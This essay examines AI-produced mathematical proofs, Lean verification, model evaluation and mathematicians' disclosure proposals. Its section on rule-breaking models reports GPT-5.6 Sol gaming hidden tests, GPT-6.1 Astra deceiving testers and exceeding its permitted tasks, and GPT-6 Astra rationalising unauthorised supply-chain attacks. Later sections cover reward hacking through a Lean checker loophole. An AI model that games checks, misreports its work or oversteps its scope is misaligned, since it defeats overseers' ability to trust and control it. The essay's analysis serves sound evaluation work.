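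In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on work of that type. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an AI agent. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent couldn't look up the findings, because they were unpublished, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

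One question was how language models adopt personas and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving inputs unlike those it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for renting processors.

The agents did all the engineering without help, except that the researchers had to fix one bug in the software the agents ran on. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

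The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They found some minor results interesting and thought the agents' initial ideas were similar to their own. But the agents gave up on those ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

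The agent working on the detector tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" and a "proof by example". Generalizing from six cases to all cases is an elementary mistake in logic, which Lean's kernel would reject in a proof but which nothing prevents in a research paper.

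Each agent could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which raised many of the same objections as the humans, including this one about six hand-designed statistics. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to start again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. A model that uses Lean can't get around a failed check in these ways, because it has no lenient kernel to choose and adding a caveat doesn't make a broken proof compile.

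Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record as the AI reviewer. That record therefore doesn't show that the AI reviewer could train better researchers the way a kernel can train better provers.

Two failures in two attempts are weak statistical evidence. Applying the previous section's formula for clean results to failures instead shows that they don't rule out a success rate as high as 78%. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. However, neither paper was close to acceptance, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures. GPT-5.6 Sol is also part of the second-placed entry on lean-eval, so at least one model that people have used to prove hard theorems did badly on this test.

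The agents' conduct was better than their research. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and they reported that the agents dropped marketable claims that the experiments didn't support. The agents were worse at following instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which alone would have led the conference to reject them.

### Skilled models that broke the rules

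GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much less well in tests by METR, an organisation whose main measure of AI systems is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR detected more exploitation of the tests by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Sol sometimes submitted unfinished work to reveal hidden tests. In another case it extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways.

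| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried, while counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Sol's cheating has therefore made its ability hard to measure. A proof checker mostly avoids this problem, because in Lean the statement is public and there is no hidden answer that would let a model skip the proof.

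OpenAI found similar problems in a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026 it said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

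The same model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. The article also reports that Jain finds it difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. Persistence is useful in a theorem prover because the kernel rejects bad arguments, so trying 10,000 of them does no harm. An equally persistent agent with access to outside services may try to get around a missing permission as it would any other obstacle.

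It is hard for outsiders to judge how bad GPT-6.1 Astra was. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original report didn't name. A comparison with a predecessor also doesn't show how often either model deceived anyone.

The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, in a smaller set of tests.

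GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried on even after testers told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. In some runs, it wrote in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then justified the action as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The tests left out OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected the simulation. Completing such an attack also takes skill, so part of the rise from 0% to 29.2% may be due to newer models succeeding where older ones would have tried and failed.

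As far as the companies have disclosed, most of these results come from different models than the famous proofs, and all of them come from different tasks. The results show that a model can be skilled without behaving well, but not how often this happens. News coverage won't show that either, because reporters cover a company shelving a model but not a model staying within its instructions. To estimate the frequency, someone would have to give the same models a fixed set of theorems and a fixed set of conduct tests, and publish every result.

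### Two readings of the Riemann proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a sign that dangerous general ability is close. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that for three decades people had named this result in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He argues that the methods behind the proof should work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI systems better at making AI systems. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which isn't weapons-grade but comes from a process that may soon produce uranium that is.

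The point about naming the problem in advance is a good one. Earlier successes might have come from AI systems solving famous problems that happened to be easy for them, but that explanation doesn't work for a problem chosen decades ago. The other complications in the previous section remain, since Alpöge steered the work and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many attempts failed. It is also less clear that the problem was named as a warning sign in quite this sense. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Understanding AI recounts, an AI system told to prove the hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware. The danger in that example is what the system does to complete the proof it was assigned.

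The opposing view is that mathematics is a special case. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about AI, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that the method is as general as many people hope. He notes that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work and that it relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in medicine. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that didn't lead to much else.

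His first reason is weakening. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, points to serious proofs that AI agents have since produced with no human input. The second reason depends on when the models used Lean. OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes argument before GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version, and First Proof's referees accepted proofs written in ordinary prose. Current models can therefore find hard proofs without a kernel checking each step, though they may have needed such checking in training. Anthropic hasn't released the full logs for the Riemann proof, so outsiders can't tell how much the search relied on Lean.

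The Deep Blue comparison isn't very convincing. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people also use Claude to write code and answer medical questions. The comparison would be fair if those other skills had hardly improved while Claude's mathematics did.

Much of the rest of the debate compares tasks that have little in common. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. According to Omni's *AI-chefen*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that many physicists would consider the atomic bomb simple homework next to the Riemann hypothesis. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that cars still can't drive themselves under all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes readers who objected that self-driving taxis already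 carry passengers. A task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines, which undermines Musk's and Wang's inference from the proof more than it undermines LeCun's complaint.

Claude's forecasting is a small piece of evidence for the sceptics. In an exchange that the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted, Claude put the chance of such an effort at the Riemann hypothesis succeeding within 40 days at 0.05%, and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Human forecasters were also badly wrong. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still for a proof in 2035, and Tao had recently suggested 2050. One missed forecast is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, and the post doesn't show that this was the version of Claude that helped Alpöge. Claude's confidence is more worrying than the miss, because a user would have found nothing in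 the answer to suggest discounting it.

Yudkowsky and Marcus reach different conclusions, but both expect AI systems to become very good at whatever can be tested definitively. They disagree about how much can be tested this way, and in particular whether AI research can. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents have beaten human experts at AI research with a fixed target, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Agents failed in the group's own tests, which required them to decide what would count as an answer. So far, only part of AI research seems to be definitively testable.

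Further shadow evaluations would help settle the question. If Yudkowsky is right, models that improve through training on checkable tasks should soon start writing papers that the original authors would accept. If mathematics is a special case, each new model will prove harder theorems, but the authors will keep rejecting its papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training one copy of a model on proofs and not another, as Huan and colleagues did on a small scale, and then giving both copies work that has no answer key.

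Companies would also have to disclose more about their methods. After OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, Marcus argued in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that without such details nobody could tell whether the system was a real step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean with no generality.

### Verified software

Computer programs are the closest thing to theorems outside mathematics, and Lean was originally designed to verify them. To verify a program, the programmer writes a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do, and then proves that the program meets it. A language model can write both the program and the proof, and the kernel checks the proof as it would any other.

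Proof is much stronger than ordinary testing. A test checks a program's results on some inputs against expected results, so a program can pass by storing the expected results, which is why Sol's use of hidden tests worked. A proof covers every possible input, so seeing the tests in advance doesn't help.

The weak point is the specification. Suppose someone asks a model for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes a specification that the output must be in increasing order. This is a valid solution in Lean:

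```
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a program that returns the empty list for any list `xs`. The theorem is that each number in the output is at most as large as every number after it, which is true because the output is empty. The kernel accepts the proof even though the program is useless.

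The specification omits the condition that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. With that condition added, `mySort` fails, and only a program that actually sorts can pass. The specification still doesn't limit running time, so a program proved to meet it could be too slow to use, taking a week to sort a customer list.

This is the same statement mismatch that occurs in mathematics, but it is worse in software. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines, whereas a specification for a tax program would have to contain the tax code, which is long, ambiguous in places and liable to change every year. If the accountant who writes the specification misreads a rule, a program that meets the specification will make the same mistake. A model can also write the specification, but Chen and colleagues' system often got formal statements wrong.

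Con-leche, one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, is itself verified software. Its specification, that it must never accept a false proof, is about as simple as a useful one can be. But a checker that rejected every file would also meet it, so Con-leche's developers still need to test it on valid proofs to find out whether it accepts them, as it did Alpöge's.

A proof about a program doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, such as a faulty processor, a stolen password or the kind of flaw in compiled code that made Trail of Bits' fake Fermat proof possible.

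Some rules of conduct can be written as a specification. "The agent may contact only these three addresses" is precise, and a program can enforce it, although Digital Trends reports that one of OpenAI's agents slipped through a gap in the company's network restrictions. "Don't deceive the developers" is much harder to specify. Nobody has a formal definition of deception that a kernel could apply, and a model looking for an action "not explicitly forbidden" would probably find one in any list of banned behaviours.

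### Why most tasks have no checker

A formal proof contains everything needed to check it, but the answer to a question in an empirical science also depends on the world. Neuroskeptic, a neuroscientist, points out that a mathematician using Lean can try any number of approaches and build on whatever passes, without worrying that a false lemma will get through. A biologist can never be that confident in a set of data. A cell line may be contaminated or a result may be a fluke, and an AI system that builds 20 further steps on it will carry the error through them. Biologists also rarely need a proof to make progress, so a perfect prover would do little to speed up their work.

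A forecast can be checked against what happens, but Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* explains why that check can mislead. If India's central bank warns that inflation will persist, bond yields may rise and credit may tighten before the bank has changed its interest rate. Inflation could then fall, and the forecast would look wrong because people had believed it. Predictions have no such effect on prime numbers, as the article notes.

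Other tasks depend on judgement, and competent judges disagree. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Training a model to satisfy one of those committees would partly teach it that committee's tastes.

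The journalist Jeremy Kahn, whom Marcus quotes, observed that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract. After a negotiation, both sides know what they agreed to, but neither finds out what a better negotiator would have got.

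## How proof results are used in evaluating models

AI companies use theorems to show what their new models can do. In August OpenAI introduced its ten results as the work of "Astra, our next major model". OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, claimed that a model the company had begun training on 28 August had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI didn't name the problems, according to IBTimes Australia, so outsiders couldn't check the total until the October release.

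The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) objects that such publicity misleadingly treats specific mathematical tasks as "metrics for the general reasoning capacities of commercial products". Its working group includes mathematicians, computer scientists and others, and the International Mathematical Union endorses the declaration.

Mathematics matters much less in safety documents, such as system cards and safety frameworks. A *system card* describes the tests a developer ran on a model, and a *safety framework* sets out which abilities would make the developer add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The frameworks Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in 2025 also covered weapons and AI research. None of the three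 set a threshold for proving theorems.

Proof results are most relevant to evaluating a model's ability to do AI research, since a model that can do original mathematics might also be able to improve AI systems. But the companies tested for that more directly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes tasks such as reproducing machine-learning papers, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 describes tasks that included speeding up code and training a simulated four-legged robot. OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of the model's conduct, which a proof could not have shown to be acceptable.

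Mathematics scores do enter independent indices. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks, including FrontierMath, into one number per model. It assumes that a model with capability *C* gets the following score on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The index uses the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. If *a* is 1, a model whose capability rises from *D* to two units above it improves its score from 50% to 88%. A rise from four units above *D* to six only improves the score from 98.2% to 99.8%. A benchmark that several models have nearly completed, like ProofBench, is therefore little help in telling those models apart.

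This formula uses percentage scores, so it can't include a single success such as a proof of a famous theorem. It also ignores abstentions, and two models that solve the same problems get the same index even if one abstains on the rest and the other gives a wrong proof for each.

Forecasters can use a single theorem as a milestone. Forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, so a proof in November 2026 is a good reason to bring forward other forecasts about research mathematics. It is a weaker reason to change a forecast of when AI systems will make few mistakes, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many mistakes the AI made before it produced the proof.

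### Training a model against a proof checker

A developer can also use a proof checker to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When Lean is the scorer, an attempt earns 1 if Lean's kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. The Leiden working group points out that developers can generate and check vast numbers of problems this way without human oversight. Developers often assume that skill at proving theorems will carry over to reasoning in general.

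A common training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a theorem and Lean accepts two, so the average reward is 0.25. Training makes the two successes, which are 0.75 above average, more likely and the six failures, which are 0.25 below average, less likely. If all eight fail, every attempt is average and the attempts provide no training signal, so developers look for problems that the model can solve some of the time.

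If the model had written in one of the six failed attempts that it had no proof, that attempt would also have received 0, so training would discourage the admission exactly as much as a wrong proof. On a theorem that the model never solves, admitting failure gets the same reward as giving a wrong proof.

The table shows how this could affect the system in the first section, which attempted 100 problems. The after-training figures are invented.

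| | Proofs presented | Correct | Solve rate | Claim precision | Correct or abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 30 | 30% | 75% | 90% |
| After training | 100 | 60 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The model now proves twice as many theorems, but it also presents 40 wrong proofs instead of 10. Lean's kernel would reject all 40, but a proof from the model that is not checked in Lean is now less likely to be right.

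A model that learns to prove more theorems may also learn to spot its own errors, and the training reward could include a penalty for wrong proofs, as in First Proof's October scoring. But a penalty can stop the model from learning to solve hard problems. If the model succeeds on 2% of attempts, gaining a point for each success and losing one for each failure, an attempt earns −0.96 points on average, while giving up earns 0. The model would learn to give up before it had found enough proofs to improve. A developer might do better to add the penalty late in training, once the model often succeeds.

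Some direct evidence shows that training can reduce abstention. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models declined unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%. Making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable reversed much of this drop, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones. The training rewarded final answers rather than Lean proofs, but the incentive is the same.

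A model can also learn to exploit the checker. In April 2025 a Lean user, Wang Jingting, noticed that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model for writing Lean proofs, were false. According to the discussion that Rute started in December 2025, the cause was `apply?`, a Lean tactic that searches the library for a result that would finish the proof. In version 4.9.0, a failed search could sometimes fill the gap with the placeholder `sorry` without printing the usual warning. A training program that checked only for errors and warnings would have rewarded those files, and a model rewarded for them would produce more.

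The command `#print axioms` would have exposed the `sorry`. Developers therefore need to run this check on every proof attempt during training, of which there may be millions, as well as on the proofs they publish. The discovery led Lean users to debate how to make training harder to cheat, and Rute to ask for the kind of standard checker that Comparator later became.

Training that rewards kernel-checked proofs should produce a high score on kernel-checked theorems. Even if the checker is sound, that score doesn't show whether the model has also learned to recognize its failures. To find out, an evaluator has to test the model on tasks the training didn't reward, such as handling false statements or writing prose proofs without access to Lean.

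### What mathematicians want companies to disclose

The Leiden Declaration, dated 2 June 2026 and signed by more than 2,600 people, calls for every paper to include a section on the tools and computing resources used. It holds humans solely responsible for correctness and citations, and it rejects press releases and blog posts as substitutes for peer review. It asks mathematicians working with industry to meet at least these standards. Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University, who co-organised the workshop behind the declaration, told Silicon Reckoner that OpenAI's unit distance result raised worries about closed access and undisclosed methods and resource use.

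The Lean community's advice is more technical and at first concerned amateurs. Rute wanted documentation of what a person must show when claiming a Lean proof of a known problem, along with challenge files for many open problems so that claimants couldn't word the problems themselves. He would allow a proof to assume an earlier result as an extra axiom if that result was too hard to formalize, but warned that each such axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust. Buzzard doubted that cranks would read any of this, since they would just believe a sycophantic language model.

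Timothy Chow, another participant, distinguished famous conjectures from the ordinary lemmas found in a preprint. A community can agree once on how to state a famous conjecture, but the average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean statement of an ordinary lemma matches the prose, even if the author is honest. Chow proposed setting that problem aside for the time being. Less than a year later, OpenAI released several hundred such papers at once.

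In August 2026, Kim Morrison launched Palomar, which Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, describes as a registry of Lean-verified mathematics. People can use it to look up whether a theorem has a checked proof. But like the lean-eval leaderboard, it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it doesn't include failed proofs.

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published a statement, which Tao posted on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, they complained that companies announce solutions "in a rush", leaving no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. They also called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Evaluators similarly use solved problems as a proxy for ability, and a proxy becomes less informative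 once companies compete to maximize it.

Not everyone agreed. Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, published an explanation of why he hadn't signed. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), predicted that the objections would "not age well". He pointed out that the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Interpreting an AI system's proofs, he said, may likewise take many mathematicians working together. His argument is a fair answer to the concern about understanding, but it doesn't address the complaint about citations.

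### The misconduct complaint

Stephen Miller's 2016 argument about packing spheres appeared without credit in OpenAI's August paper. He told Scientific American that the omissions seemed "completely systematic" and pointed to research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, put more of the blame on publicity. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best in the paper to credit the ideas behind the sofic result, but that the company, with its "big PR machine", wanted the result to sound as impressive as possible.

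Melanie Wood of Harvard had already made the same complaint about the unit distance proof. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, she said that the proof left very similar ideas uncredited, and that if a human had known of those ideas and not cited them, it would have been "professional malpractice".

Whether this was misconduct depends partly on what people at OpenAI knew, which the proofs can't show. Either way, the missing citations matter to an evaluator because they make a combination of published ideas look original.

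OpenAI told Scientific American that it takes responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. It also promised small updates to the paper. The company disagrees with the Leiden Declaration's position that credit belongs only to humans, arguing that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent how it was produced. OpenAI's position is more useful for evaluating the system because it requires a record of who did what.

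### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI responded to the medallists by approaching some mathematicians about joining an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Gowers, Wood, Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. They are unpaid, will advise any AI company, and have no power over any company's decisions.

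In its announcement of the group, quoted by NPR, OpenAI wrote that the members would not advise it on "how to pace our internal progress on mathematics". In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) acknowledges that companies can ignore the group's advice, and he expects them to spin it. He joined because refusing would have let OpenAI portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites". One reader asked why companies that cared about academic standards hadn't just hired academics.

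AGMAI collected over 600 responses from mathematicians and published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, on 29 September 2026. The document first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The rules that follow are for companies that do so anyway. For each result, a company should publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should formalize the proof as far as possible and supply a challenge file for Comparator. If it releases many results together, it should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" the models failed to solve.

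OpenAI's October release came a week later. The company says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* that the recommendations informed the release, but it still withheld the prompts and the model's name. Elbadil's *معايير الرياضيات تتجاوز حلول الذكاء الاصطناعي الحالية* reports that OpenAI also left out the machine-readable links between prose and Lean that AGMAI had suggested, and that AGMAI has left other mathematicians to judge whether OpenAI complied.

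### What an evaluator needs

The proposals were mainly meant to protect mathematics, so it isn't surprising that they fit the evaluation of models imperfectly.

| An evaluator needs | Leiden Declaration | AGMAI | Advice from Rute and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems fixed in advance | No | Explain the choice afterwards | Fix the formal statement only |
| All attempts counted | No | Count comparable failed problems in large releases | No |
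| Computing cost | Yes | Yes, for each result | No |
| Human help | Disclose tools | Publish the prompts and how AI came to be used | No |
| Prose matched to Lean | Treats mismatch as a risk | Challenge file, and links if possible | Challenge file |
| Wrong claims and abstentions | No | No | No |
| Outside access to the model | Favours public tools | Yes, before testing advanced problems | No |

AGMAI's rules come closest, but they let the company decide which problems are "of comparable difficulty". OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published 372 families of results. If it decided that only 400 of the unsolved problems were comparable, it would appear to have solved 372 out of 772, or 48%, instead of about 9%.

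Under this rule, a company that announces one result at a time also doesn't have to count failures. It only has to document how it came to use AI on that problem. An announcement about Navier–Stokes, for example, could omit the work on other problems. NPR reports that OpenAI used about 300 billion tokens on all the Millennium problems and a few others, and that 130 billion of these went to Navier–Stokes. More than half of the tokens went to other problems, including the remaining Millennium problems, for which OpenAI announced no solution at the time.

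None of the proposals separates wrong proofs from admissions of failure, so a company could follow every AGMAI rule and still leave readers unable to calculate claim precision.

### A worked report

OpenAI's August announcement is a convenient example because it is short and fairly typical. The table organizes what the company published by the information an evaluator would want.

| Entry | Published record | Status |
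|---|---|---|
| Model and access | An internal version of Astra, not yet available to outsiders | Partly filled |
| How the company chose the problems | Long-standing open problems, with no selection rule | Blank |
| Problems attempted | No figure | Blank |
| Attempts per problem | No figure | Blank |
| Correct proofs | Ten results, each with a Lean certificate | Filled |
| Wrong proofs presented | No figure | Blank |
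| Abstentions | No figure | Blank |
| Computing cost | About $2,000 in tokens for the ten solutions | Partly filled |
| Human help | People helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs; the system produced the arguments | Partly filled |
| Match between prose and Lean | A list of 12 formal statements, which AI agents had reviewed | Partly filled |
| Earlier work used | Incomplete at first, with corrections promised after complaints | Partly filled |

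An internal version of Astra proved ten selected results, and Lean has checked the proofs. Finding them cost about $2,000 in tokens. People helped with the manuscripts and the Lean code. It is not known what share of the problems it attempted the model solved, or what share of the proofs it claimed were correct.

The solve rate would be 100% if OpenAI tried only these ten problems and 1% if it tried 1,000. If the model also presented 30 wrong proofs, its claim precision would be 25%. The ten successes are the only number available for these two calculations, and the others are among the five blank entries.

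OpenAI's October release gives the number of problems attempted but doesn't name the model. An outside test can give a much fuller record. In First Proof in June, for example, ProofCouncil worked without human help on ten problems set in advance. It presented eight proofs, six of which passed, and admitted one failure.

### What each requirement would cost

Committing to a list of problems before a test takes very little effort. A company could publish a hash of its list and reveal the list after the test. Anyone could then confirm that the list hadn't changed, and rivals wouldn't learn in advance what the company was working on. However, the company could no longer switch freely to whatever looked promising. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort because of a rumour, and under this rule it would have had to register the new target first.

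Counting attempts also takes little extra work, since the company's computers already have to start each one. Publishing the count probably weakens the publicity, because "372 of 4,000" sounds less impressive than "hundreds of open problems". OpenAI published the 4,000 figure, so it apparently accepts that drawback. It has been less willing to release prompts, which could help competitors get similar results.

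Formalization is getting faster. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof, though specialists are still needed to match the prose to the code. AGMAI would allow a company to publish without a Lean version if waiting for one would cause an unacceptable delay. It also calls for companies to help fund the work of understanding their proofs, with existing non-profits deciding who gets the money.

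Reporting wrong claims would be the most time-consuming requirement if experts had to read every answer. More than 3,600 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems produced no published family. At First Proof's June pace, refereeing one answer for each would take roughly 5,600 days of expert time. But software could first set aside answers containing a plain statement that the attempt failed, and experts could referee a random sample of the rest. A sample of 100 would take about 150 days of expert time, or five days for 30 referees, and would estimate the share of wrong proofs to within about ten percentage points. Refereeing might take longer than this, because answers to open problems can be longer than First Proof's and there is no human solution to compare them with.

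Outside access is the hardest issue to agree on. OpenAI writes that it is still working out how to deploy its mathematical abilities more broadly. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, objects to the whole enterprise, so better disclosure wouldn't satisfy it. In The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the association calls the release of more than 700 files a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

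AGMAI's request that companies stop testing advanced problems on private models also conflicts with safety evaluators' wish to test models before release. Using problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published would reduce the conflict. Outside organisers could run the private model on these problems, as First Proof does with its entrants, and count every wrong proof and abstention. This would avoid letting the company use up open problems that mathematicians are still working on.
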